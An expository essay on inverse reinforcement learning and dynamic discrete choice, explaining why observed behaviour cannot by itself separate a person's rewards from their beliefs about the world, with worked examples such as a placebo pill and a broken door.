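# Can a learner separate what people value from how the world works when it infers both?

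## What the learner sees and what it has to infer

People's behaviour is evidence of what they value. Economists use it to estimate preferences from purchases, job choices and other records, and computer scientists use it to give machines goals that nobody could write down in full. The computer scientists' method, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), uses observed behaviour to infer a reward function, which represents a person's values numerically. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published use, in which Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. But behaviour also depends on what people believe their actions will do, and on how well they turn values and beliefs into choices. Researchers in econometrics, decision theory, causal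 inference and machine learning have all studied whether a learner can recover these things separately or only some blend of them.

Suppose someone with a cold takes a herbal pill most evenings, and the pill has no effect on colds. They may believe that it works, or they may know that it doesn't and take it because they like the routine or because it pleases the relative who bought it. An observer who records only whether the person takes a pill each evening sees the same thing in both cases. Can a learner find out which it is, and from what evidence?

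Asking people does not always reveal whether their choices reflect their values or their beliefs about the world. Researchers at the Harvard School of Public Health telephoned about 1,600 US adults for a survey published in 2012, and about 38% had taken a dietary supplement in the previous two years, not counting vitamins and minerals. Only 25.4% of the users said they would stop if public health authorities called the supplements ineffective, according to HealthDay's *Nearly 40 Percent of Adults Take Dietary Supplements*. Live Science's *Supplements' Effectiveness Not a Concern for Many* took this to mean that many users don't care whether supplements work. Yet users who distrust the authorities would give the same answer even if they cared a great deal about effectiveness.

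Knowing what is in the pill does not settle it either. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) pooled 60 randomised trials with 4,648 participants, in which researchers gave one group a placebo and told them so. Researchers in such trials usually also tell participants that the placebo effect is powerful, so a participant can know the pill is inert and still expect to feel better.

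### The pieces of the model

Economists and computer scientists usually describe such situations with a Markov decision process, a model of someone who acts repeatedly in a world that changes partly by chance. "Markov" means that the model assumes what happens next depends only on the current situation and action. The description of the situation can include as much history as necessary, which makes this assumption less restrictive than it sounds.

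A state $s$ is the situation at one moment, which here is either ill or well. An action $a$ is something the person can do in that state, such as taking the pill or skipping it. The true dynamics, $T(s'|s,a)$, are the actual probabilities that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to each next state $s'$. If 30% of ill people wake up well whether or not they take the pill, the pill is useless, and $T$ is the same for both actions.

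The reward function $r(s,a)$ scores each combination of state and action by how much the person values it. It covers everything they care about, including health, the price of the pill and the comfort of the routine. The discount factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards matter, so a reward $t$ steps away counts $\beta^t$ times as much as it would now. The policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the person takes action $a$ in state $s$, and it is all that behaviour alone can reveal.

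The simplest form of the model assumes that the person knows $T$. Real people often don't, so they act on believed dynamics, $B(s'|s,a)$, which are the probabilities they expect. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) gives the examples of hitting a tennis ball into the net and skidding on an icy road, and cites a classic finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how a projectile will move. Such people may be choosing almost perfectly for the world they believe they are in. Similarly, the person who believes in the pill might put the chance of waking up well after taking it at 50%, when the true figure is 30%.

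Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, connect values to behaviour with a planner, a function that maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality, including biases, forgetfulness, false beliefs and a limited ability to look ahead. A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy form a decomposition of that policy. This definition places believed dynamics in the planner, but it helps to count them separately because beliefs, unlike impatience, can be true or false. The discount factor stays in the planner.

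The learner sees one policy and has to infer the true dynamics, the believed dynamics, the reward function and the rest of the planner.

### What each kind of record can show

A typical data set is a long list of triples $(s, a, s')$. For example, the person was ill ($s$), took the pill ($a$), and was still ill in the morning ($s'$). The list does not include rewards, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, says this omission is what makes the problem "inverse".

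The step from $s$ and $a$ to $s'$ depends on the world, so with enough triples a learner can estimate $T$ by counting how often each outcome followed each action, at least for the actions that the person sometimes takes. The person's reward function, believed dynamics and the rest of the planner jointly determine which $a$ they choose in $s$. The true dynamics affect that choice only by shaping what the person believes. Reddy and colleagues point out that a learner therefore cannot estimate $B$ by fitting a model to recorded outcomes, because the person's action indirectly reflects the outcome they expected, which may never have occurred.

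Economists have usually closed this gap by assuming rational expectations, meaning that $B$ equals $T$, so recorded outcomes can be used to estimate both. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) finds this assumption implausible as a general rule. For example, young people deciding whether to go to college have to estimate how schooling will affect their earnings, and even labour economists, who have far more data, disagree about the answer.

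Manski also uses a small example to show how much the preferences a researcher infers can depend on the beliefs the researcher assumes. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of a sum of money to a responder, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimental economists have interpreted as a preference for fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer, combining two possible sets of preferences with three possible sets of beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. Each type cares either about its own payoff alone or about the product of both players' payoffs. Four of the six types offer exactly half.

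In one of the selfish cases, the proposer believes the chance of acceptance equals the share $c$ on offer. Offering $c$ then earns $(1-c)c$ of the money on average, which is largest when $c$ is one half. The other two types offer a quarter and two thirds, so offers give some information about the proposer. But an even split could come from a fair proposer or from a selfish one who fears refusal.

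### From rewards and beliefs to choices

To reason backwards from choices, a learner needs a rule that runs forwards, from rewards and beliefs to choices. The most common is softmax choice, also known as noisy or Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely but no action is impossible:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\sigma)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total value that the person attaches to action $a$ in state $s$, and the sum in the denominator runs over all available actions $a'$, so that the probabilities add up to one. The number $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. As it shrinks towards zero the person always picks the best action, and as it grows the choice approaches a random draw. The values themselves come from the soft Bellman equation, here in two parts:

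$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} B(s'|s,a)\, V(s')$$

$$V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_{a} \exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)$$

The first line adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the possible next states, each weighted by the probability the person assigns to it. The second line gives $V(s)$, the value of being in state $s$ before choosing. It behaves like a softened maximum, never below the best available $Q$ and never more than $\sigma$ times the logarithm of the number of actions above it. $Q$ and $V$ are defined in terms of each other, but for any given $r$, $B$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$ exactly one solution exists, and repeated substitution from any starting guess converges to it. Many versions of the equation use $T$ in place of $B$. Because people plan with the probabilities they believe, this is harmless only under rational expectations.

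The pill example shows that people with different beliefs and values can behave the same way. Suppose that only an ill person has a choice to make, and set $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.9$. The believer thinks that the pill raises the chance of waking up well from 0.3 to 0.5, values being well at 10 more than being ill, and gives the price and taste a combined value of $-0.8$. For the believer, taking the pill is better than skipping it by $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 = 1$. The other person knows that the pill changes nothing, but enjoys the routine enough to outweigh the price and taste by 1. The softmax rule therefore gives both people the same probability of taking the pill, about 73%.

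Econometricians arrived at these equations in the 1980s through dynamic discrete choice, the estimation of preferences from sequences of choices. Machine learning researchers arrived at them independently through IRL, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000 and Ziebart and colleagues had put into this form by 2010.

The two fields explain the randomness differently. In dynamic discrete choice, the person always picks the best option, but their choices look random because outsiders cannot see the temporary influences on their taste. In the IRL version, the person values randomness itself and gets a bonus for spreading their choices out. Kang proves that both accounts imply the same distribution of states, actions and next states when their scales are matched, so no amount of such data could distinguish them.

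### Identifiable, or merely short of data

An unknown is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) asks whether we would know the unknown's value if we knew the entire population from which the data come. This question logically precedes estimation, and if the answer is no, better statistical methods cannot help.

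This problem is different from having too little data. After ten evenings the learner has only a rough idea of how often the person takes the pill. After ten thousand it can be confident that the figure is close to 73%. But the believer and the lover of routine both take it 73% of the time, so the extra evenings don't help the learner tell them apart. Econometricians first met this problem in markets. According to Lewbel, Philip Wright pointed out in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which oddly sloped upwards, was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. More prices and quantities of the same kind would have given a more precise estimate of the same misleading curve. In such cases, a different kind of data or a further assumption helps.

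A learner of human values can have far more numbers to infer than it observes. In a world with ten states and three actions, a policy consists of 20 free numbers, two for each state, because the three probabilities must add up to one. The reward function has 30 entries, the believed dynamics have 270 free numbers, and the discount factor adds one more. Rawat and Rust make the same kind of comparison and conclude that, without further restrictions, the policy only partially identifies what produced it, narrowing the candidates to a set. For example, someone who refuses a bitter medicine that works may hate the taste, or may care little about next week. Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that choice probabilities alone cannot separate the discount factor from current payoffs, a result that *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) treats as background.

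Armstrong and Mindermann assume a learner that already knows the person's policy and the true dynamics perfectly, so it can predict every action and would learn nothing from more data. Even if this learner also knows the planner, it can't fully determine the reward function, because certain changes to that function, called potential shaping, don't change the policy. They prove that if the learner knows nothing about the planner, every reward function is compatible with the policy.

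### Why the policy is not enough

A learner that only has to predict or copy someone in familiar situations can ignore most of this. It can use imitation learning, which learns the policy directly from pairs of states and actions without assuming that the actions serve any purpose.

Helping is harder, because a copy of the policy includes the person's mistakes. A helper who thinks the person takes the pill because of a false belief would mention the evidence or suggest something that works, while a helper who thinks the person takes it because of the routine would keep the cupboard stocked. Reddy and colleagues built a program to give the first kind of help in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The program first estimates the player's believed dynamics from tasks with known rewards. When the player then presses a key, the program infers where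 the player expects the craft to go and takes the action that comes closest to that result under the true dynamics. An IRL method that assumed $B$ equal to $T$ would treat the player's errors as evidence of what the player wants, and would learn the wrong reward function.

Separating what people value from how the world works also matters when the dynamics change. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Fu and colleagues, who disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. A program trained by imitation failed completely, but one that had recovered a reward function could use it to develop a new, crawling gait.

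Economic policy raises the same difficulty. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that there is almost no record of how Danes behave under a lower one. In a 2022 study that Rawat and Rust also describe, Gillingham and colleagues estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed the effects of different taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

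Forecasts of this kind need both the believed and the true dynamics. What people will do after a change depends on their rewards, their planner and what they now believe, but how well their choices turn out for them depends on their rewards and the true dynamics. A driver who hasn't heard that the tax has fallen will keep the old car running, even if a new one would now suit them better.

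## What behaviour reveals about reward when the dynamics are known

The learner's task is easiest when the person follows the softmax rule and both of them know how the world works, so that the person's believed dynamics equal the true dynamics $T$. If the learner also knows the discount factor $\beta$ and the noise $\sigma$, only the reward function is unknown. Even then, the learner cannot determine the reward function by watching the person in a single environment, however long it watches.

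### From frequencies to rewards

A person who follows the softmax rule takes every action now and then. As long as every state stays within reach, the learner can count how often each action occurs in each state until it knows the policy $\pi$ as precisely as it likes. The softmax rule connects these frequencies to the action values $Q$ and the state values $V$:

$$\sigma \log \pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

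Subtracting the same equation for a second action $a'$ removes $V(s)$:

$$\sigma \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a'|s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

The action frequencies in a state therefore determine only the differences between its action values. The person with a cold takes the pill 73% of the time, or at odds of about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so with $\sigma = 1$ taking the pill is worth about 1 more than skipping it. If both actions were worth 50 more, the person would take the pill just as often.

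To get from action values to rewards, replace $Q$ in the first equation with its definition from the soft Bellman equation and rearrange:

$$r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

The learner knows everything on the right-hand side except $V$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that for any $V$ assigning a number to each state, exactly one reward function has those state values and produces the observed policy.

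With this reward, $Q(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a|s) + V(s)$ solves the soft Bellman equation. The softened maximum of these action values is $V(s) + \sigma \log \sum_a \pi(a|s)$, which equals $V(s)$ because the probabilities add up to one. The equation has only one solution, and applying the softmax rule to it gives back $\pi$. In the world with ten states and three actions, the ten numbers that the policy does not determine are the values of the ten states.

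### Potential shaping

Two reward functions that fit the same policy can differ only through $V$. If $\Phi(s)$ is the amount by which $V(s)$ is lower under the second, the formula above gives

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential shaping, and the potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state the person reaches and subtracts the potential of the state they leave. Over a long run, each subtraction cancels the addition from the step before. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the person can't change that.

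Kang proves directly that shaping does not change behaviour. Lowering every action value in a state by $\Phi(s)$ also lowers $V(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the lowered values satisfy the soft Bellman equation for $r'$. The differences between action values stay the same, so the policy does too. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002, for dynamic discrete choice, that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity of this kind.

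The idea came from work on designing rewards rather than inferring them. Programmers often add extra rewards to speed up training, which can accidentally change what the program learns to do. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that adding a difference of potentials never changes which policies are best. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, it is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policies without further assumptions about the environment.

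### The broken door

Ambiguity that never affects behaviour is harmless as long as the world stays the same. Suppose a person is in room A, which has a door to room B. They can stay in A for a reward of 0.1, or go to B for no immediate reward. Once in B, they receive a reward of 1 at every step for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, being in B is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, so going is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Staying for one step and then going is worth $0.1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.2$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the person goes more than 99.9% of the time.

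Suppose we shape this reward with a potential of 10 on B and 0 on A. The reward for going becomes $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, the reward for each step in B becomes $1 + 0.9 \times 10 - 10 = 0$, and the reward for staying in A remains 0.1. Going still has a value of 9 and staying has a value of 8.2, so the behaviour is the same.

Then the door breaks, and "go" leads back to A. The two reward functions now give very different behaviour:

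| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in A pays | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Going pays | 0 | 9 |
| Each step in B pays | 1 | 0 |
| Choice while the door works | goes, over 99.9% | goes, over 99.9% |
| Choice once the door is broken | stays, 73% | goes, practically always |

A robot that had learned the shaped reward would push at the broken door forever. The reward of 9 for pushing is the discounted value of B multiplied by the probability (here 1) that the door leads to B, so the reward function contains part of the true dynamics.

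Ng, Harada and Russell attach the bonus to the move from A to B rather than to the action. Their version still works when the door breaks, because someone who ends up back in A earns no bonus. But a learner that has only seen the door work can't tell whether the person values pushing it or reaching B.

### Which ambiguities an experiment can remove

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied a person who always picks the best action. They described all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Their condition, for rewards $R$ that depend only on the state, is that for every action $a$

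$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \beta P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, $P_\pi$ is the same table under the observed policy, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I - \beta P_\pi)^{-1} R$ gives the value of following the policy from each state. So the condition requires the person's chosen action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action.

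Optimal choices show only that the rejected options are no better than the chosen ones. Many reward functions satisfy these inequalities, including one that is zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal. If people instead choose by softmax, how often they pick the worse option also indicates how much worse it is.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the ambiguities that matter from those that don't. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the best policies the same in every possible environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states, for example, differ from rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 only in scale and zero point. They call this representational unidentifiability, and include under it the case of a constant reward, which is consistent with any behaviour. Experimental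 unidentifiability is the ambiguity that remains because the learner has not watched the person in the right environments. The ambiguity between the two rewards in the door example is experimental, since breaking the door resolves it.

They then show that a learner able to set the dynamics at will could quickly remove this ambiguity through experiments. The learner pairs the states and lets the person choose which state in each pair to live in. Each round halves the candidates for the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst. For every other state, the person chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and the learner adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the allowed error.

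Real experimenters can't rearrange the world so freely, so Amin and Singh also tried a simulated animal in mazes whose walls the learner could move. One of the 100 squares had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best of 1,300 ways of inferring these rewards from a single maze gave an error above 5 on the worst-estimated square. An animal that always heads for the square with the highest reward shows little about the others. Moving the walls can reveal more by putting that square far away and a lesser one close by. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which Amin and Singh wrote with Jiang, extends the approach to learning from a series of tasks and applying the result to new ones.

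### Why two environments can be enough

With softmax choice, Cao and colleagues show that two environments usually suffice. Suppose the same reward function drives behaviour in both, with policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, dynamics $T_1$ and $T_2$, and discount factors $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. The formula for the reward holds in each environment, and both versions must give the same answer:

$$\sigma \log \pi_1(a|s) + V_1(s) - \beta_1 \sum_{s'} T_1(s'|s,a) V_1(s') = \sigma \log \pi_2(a|s) + V_2(s) - \beta_2 \sum_{s'} T_2(s'|s,a) V_2(s')$$

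There is one such equation for each combination of state and action, and the unknowns are two values for each state. With ten states and three actions, that makes 30 equations in 20 unknowns. They determine the reward up to a constant if the two environments are what Cao and colleagues call value-distinguishing. This means that the equation

$$w_1(s) - \beta_1 \sum_{s'} T_1(s'|s,a) w_1(s') = w_2(s) - \beta_2 \sum_{s'} T_2(s'|s,a) w_2(s')$$

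holds for all states and actions only when at least one of the functions $w_1$ and $w_2$ is constant.

If two reward functions fit the policies from both environments, their difference must be a potential shaping in each. Shaping depends on the dynamics, so a change that counts as shaping in one environment generally doesn't in another. If only constants qualify in both, the two reward functions differ by a constant. Conversely, *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that if non-trivial potentials match across the two environments, at least two reward functions fit everything the learner has seen. Skalse and colleagues, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), generalise the point to other kinds of data. Certain changes to the reward can't be detected from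 each source, so combining sources helps when those changes differ between them.

The working door and the broken door pass this test. When the door is broken, the person stays 73% of the time, so the reward for staying is 0.1 higher than the reward for going. When the door works, going is better than staying by 0.8 overall, despite its immediate reward being 0.1 lower. Future rewards must therefore contribute 0.9, so before discounting, the value of B is 1 higher than the value of A. Someone in A almost always goes when the door works, so the value of A is the reward for going plus 0.9 times the value of B. The reward for a step in B must therefore be 1 higher than the reward for going. These differences rule out the shaped reward, and setting the reward for going to zero gives the true numbers.

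Cao and colleagues can determine the scale of the reward as well as its shape because they assume that the learner knows the noise level $\sigma$. If the learner doesn't know $\sigma$, it can't determine the scale, because doubling both $\sigma$ and all the rewards produces the same behaviour.

### When the second environment does not help

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the condition into one that a computer can check. It arranges the coefficients of the equations in a matrix with two columns for each state. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank (the number of linearly independent columns) is one less than its number of columns. The difference of one corresponds to the constant.

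Their test also covers two people who live in the same environment and want the same things but differ in patience. This works in the door example because someone who cared nothing for the future would stay and collect the 0.1, which shows the reward for staying compared with going. In practice, it is hard to know whether two people share a reward function, or how patient each of them is.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee a usable estimate. Cao and colleagues warn that when the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the measured frequencies can become large errors in the reward. If the second door opened 99% of the time instead of never, the equations would still have a unique solution up to a constant, but errors in the frequencies would distort the estimated gap between the values of A and B a hundred times as much. Rolland and colleagues add that small errors in the estimated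 dynamics can change the rank, so they give a version of the test for approximate dynamics.

Some rewards stay hidden however many environments the learner tries. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state, such as the weather, changes in a way that depends only on its own past. From a commuter's choices between walking and taking the bus, the learner can infer how much rain puts them off walking, but not how much they enjoy a sunny day in itself, because the sunshine comes with either choice. This doesn't matter for predicting the commute, but it would matter to a helper deciding whether to suggest a move to a sunnier city.

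### Choosing environments and counting demonstrations

These theorems assume that the learner already knows the policy exactly in each environment. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) ask which environments to use when demonstrations are hard to collect. Their learner first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information about the parts of the reward it still knows poorly. The paper bounds how much worse the learned reward performs than the true one in the worst of these environments. After the initial cycling, this bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments available.

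They tested this on sets of 100 random mazes with three goals of unknown value. A version without the warm-up was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes was after 100. The full method caught up with that version after about 60, so the warm-up seems longer than necessary. The learner often picked mazes in which the person could not reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, a softmax chooser wanders evenly, which shows that all the ordinary squares give the same reward. The broken door is similarly informative because it removes the future benefit, leaving only the immediate reward to influence the person's choice.

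How much the choice of environment matters depends on which environments are available. Villin and colleagues also used sets of ten randomly generated environments and measured the worst loss of reward across 1,000 new ones. When the ten were about equally different from one another, the loss was 0.029 with active choice, 0.032 with cycling and 0.18 with a single environment. When some of the ten were near-duplicates and others unusual, the loss was 0.13 with active choice, 0.20 with cycling and 0.24 with a single environment. The demonstrators in all these tests were simulated softmax choosers whose noise level the learner knew, so the results don't show how well the method would work with people. No number of demonstrations can reduce the error from parts of the reward that none of the available environments exposes.

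The same limit applies to results on how much data a learner needs. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that the mismatch between learned and demonstrated behaviour shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees shrank with $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a tenfold improvement took a hundred times the data instead of ten times. The squared error in the feature weights also shrinks at the faster rate, but their error measure ignores changes in the weights that behaviour cannot reveal. A learner that only sees the working door can therefore estimate its 99.9% from fewer demonstrations, but it still cannot tell what a push is worth.

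### Doing without a second environment

Often the learner has only one environment and must get the missing numbers elsewhere. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour as a deadline approaches can determine the reward up to a constant, if the final step and its payoff are known and the rewards don't change over time. Someone in room A with one step left gains nothing by moving to B and will usually stay. The person must also be able to reach every state, and their actions must lead to sufficiently varied paths.

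Another option is to limit what the reward can depend on. Fu and colleagues' method, which they used to transfer a reward to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs, is designed to learn the reward and the potential as separate functions. Kang shows that the ideal solution to its training objective recovers only the logarithm of the policy, which adds nothing to what the choice frequencies already give. Separating out the reward requires further conditions, including that the reward depend only on the state and that actions have deterministic outcomes. If the reward may also depend on the action, the shaping ambiguity returns.

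The learner can also choose a reward by convention. The simplest convention sets every $V(s)$ to zero, which makes the reward equal to $\sigma \log \pi(a|s)$. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods implicitly do something equivalent, and so treat the person as if they cared only about the present. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) use this log-policy in place of the true reward, which is enough to compare policies within the same world. To get a unique reward function, they fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy. The common practice of fixing the reward of one action per state is a special case. They also provide confidence intervals for quantities computed from such rewards, without assuming a particular form for the reward function.

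A convention supplies the numbers that behaviour leaves open, so predictions for a changed world are only as accurate as those numbers. In the door example, the log-policy gives staying a reward of about $-0.8$, and gives going and room B rewards of about zero. These rewards fit behaviour with the working door perfectly, but once the door is broken, they wrongly predict that the person will keep pushing more than 99.9% of the time. Fixing an average reward in each state wouldn't avoid this error by itself, because room B has only one action, so the learner would have to specify B's reward directly.

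### The person must know the dynamics too

All these results use $T$ both for where actions lead and for where the person expects them to lead. Cao et al., Rolland et al., and Villin et al. all assume the person has rational expectations in every environment, even one that an experimenter has just rearranged.

Suppose the person in room A doesn't know the door is broken and expects each push to open it. They go more than 99.9% of the time in both environments. The learner knows the true dynamics of both, and the pair of environments still passes the test. From the broken door, the learner infers that the reward for going is 0.8 higher than the reward for staying. From the working door, where going is again better by 0.8, it infers that being in B is worth no more than being in A. The equations have a solution, unique up to a constant, in which the person doesn't care about B and likes pushing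 the door. More demonstrations of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise.

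## How beliefs and desires can stand in for each other

The learner that watched someone push a broken door inferred that the person liked pushing doors, because it assumed the person knew the door was broken. Without that assumption, two explanations fit the behaviour. The person may expect the door to open and want to be in room B, or may know it won't open and enjoy pushing it. Under both explanations, pushing is worth 0.8 more to the person than staying, so both predict the same choices.

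A single choice shows how beliefs and desires trade off. Suppose that whenever a person falls ill they decide whether to take a pill that is free and tasteless, and they care only about recovering. Let $g$ be the amount by which they believe the pill raises their chance of recovery, and let $v$ be how much more they value being well than being ill. Under softmax choice with $\sigma = 1$, the log-odds of taking the pill are

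$$\log \frac{\pi(\text{take})}{\pi(\text{skip})} = g \times v$$

If the person takes the pill about 60% of the time, the log-odds of taking it are 0.4. A believed gain of 0.8 and a value of 0.5 would explain this, since $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. So would a believed gain of 0.2 and a value of 2, or a believed gain of $-0.8$ and a value of $-0.5$. The last pair describes someone who thinks the pill does harm and wants to be harmed. It fits the frequencies exactly as well as the others, even though it sounds perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers a general version of this double reversal, in which both the planner and the reward function change sign.

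The frequencies do rule out some combinations. The pill can't change the probability of recovery by more than 1, so the person must value either recovery or staying ill at 0.4 or more. They also can't think the pill is useless, because then they would take it only half the time. But these conclusions rely on the assumption that only recovery matters to the person. If taking the pill has a value $c$ of its own, the log-odds become $gv + c$, and someone who knows the pill is useless but values the routine at 0.4 also takes it 60% of the time.

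The explanations lead to different predictions when beliefs change. Suppose a doctor persuades each of these people that the pill raises the chance of recovery by 0.1. Someone who values recovery at 2 will now take the pill 55% of the time, someone who values it at 0.5 will take it 51% of the time, and the person who wants to stay ill will take it 49% of the time. A learner given only the original 60% can't tell which of these rates to expect.

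### A reward function that fits any belief

When people act over many steps, the learner has even more freedom. Consider the log-policy, $r_0(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a|s)$, which some researchers use as a stand-in for the true reward when the dynamics are known. This reward function reproduces the policy whatever the person believes about the dynamics. To prove it, guess that $V(s) = 0$ in every state. The action values are then

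$$Q(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a|s) + \beta \sum_{s'} B(s'|s,a) \times 0 = \sigma \log \pi(a|s)$$

and the value of each state is

$$V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_a \exp(\log \pi(a|s)) = \sigma \log \sum_a \pi(a|s) = \sigma \log 1 = 0$$

This confirms the guess, and these are the only possible values because the soft Bellman equation has only one solution. Applying the softmax rule to $Q$ gives back $\pi$.

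van der Laan and colleagues do this calculation with the true dynamics. But the believed dynamics $B$ appear in it only multiplied by zero, so the same proof works for every $B$, and for every discount factor too. A person with this reward function finds all states equally good, so it makes no difference to them where their actions lead.

A learner that allows any reward function can therefore infer nothing about believed dynamics from behaviour in one environment. Even knowing the true dynamics exactly won't help, because the proof doesn't use them.

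The problem doesn't depend on the person being indifferent between states. For any believed dynamics $B$ and any state values $V$, the reward function

$$r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} B(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

also produces the policy. This is the formula for recovering rewards under known dynamics, with $B$ in place of $T$. In the door example, suppose that being in room A is worth 9 and being in room B is worth 10. If the person is certain that the door opens, the reward for pushing it is 0. If they think it opens half the time, a reward of 0.45 for pushing produces the same behaviour, and if they think it never opens, the reward has to be 0.9. Each loss of ten percentage points in the believed chance can be made up by another 0.09 of enjoyment.

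Even in a small world, the policy leaves much about beliefs and desires undetermined. With three states and two actions, the policy has 3 free numbers. If the noise level is held fixed, the learner must infer 19 unknowns from them: 6 for the reward function, 12 for the believed dynamics and 1 for the discount factor.

Rawat and Rust's formula gives 22 for this case. It counts all three next-state probabilities for each state-action pair, although only two are free, and it counts rewards for only one of the two actions. Either total is far larger than the policy's 3.

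The difference between 19 and 3 is 16, which is how many numbers a learner can choose freely when it uses the reward formula above. These are the 12 believed probabilities, the discount factor and the three state values. Whatever the learner chooses, the formula then gives six rewards that fit. A program that searches for beliefs and rewards together can therefore settle on beliefs that are wishful thinking and still predict every choice correctly.

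### Why bets do not reveal beliefs

Decision theorists met the same problem when they tried to infer probabilities from bets. They use "state" for one of the ways the world might turn out, such as a patient recovering, rather than for the situation in which someone acts. A bet $f$ pays $f(s)$ if state $s$ occurs. Someone with probabilities $\mu(s)$ and a utility function $u_s$ for each state values the bet at

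$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,u_s(f(s))$$

In 1954 Leonard Savage showed that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, they choose as if they were maximising an expected utility of this kind. Savage's method gives unique probabilities, but only if the same utility function applies in every state. Without that condition, we can replace $\mu$ with any other probabilities $\tilde\mu$, as long as none of them is zero, and rescale the utilities to match:

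$$\tilde u_s = \frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde\mu(s)}\,u_s$$

Every product $\tilde\mu(s)\,\tilde u_s$ equals the original $\mu(s)\,u_s$, so every bet keeps its value and every choice stays the same. For example, we can halve a state's probability if we double the utility of everything that happens in it. As Drèze puts it, probabilities and utility scales enter the calculation only as products. This is the pill problem again, with a separate product for each state.

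*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) shows how large the error can be. A man is paralysed by a neurological illness, and his wife privately believes he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money would mean much more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. She will pay at most $10,000 for an insurance policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. An observer who assumed she valued every dollar equally in both cases would conclude that she gives him a 10% chance of staying paralysed, when she believes it is 90%.

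If a dollar were worth the same to her in both states, this price would mean she believed he had a 90% chance of recovering. Her real belief of 10% fits the same price if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers as when he doesn't. An employer who wanted to renew the man's contract only if his chance of recovery exceeded 80%, and who trusted the inferred 90%, would renew it by mistake.

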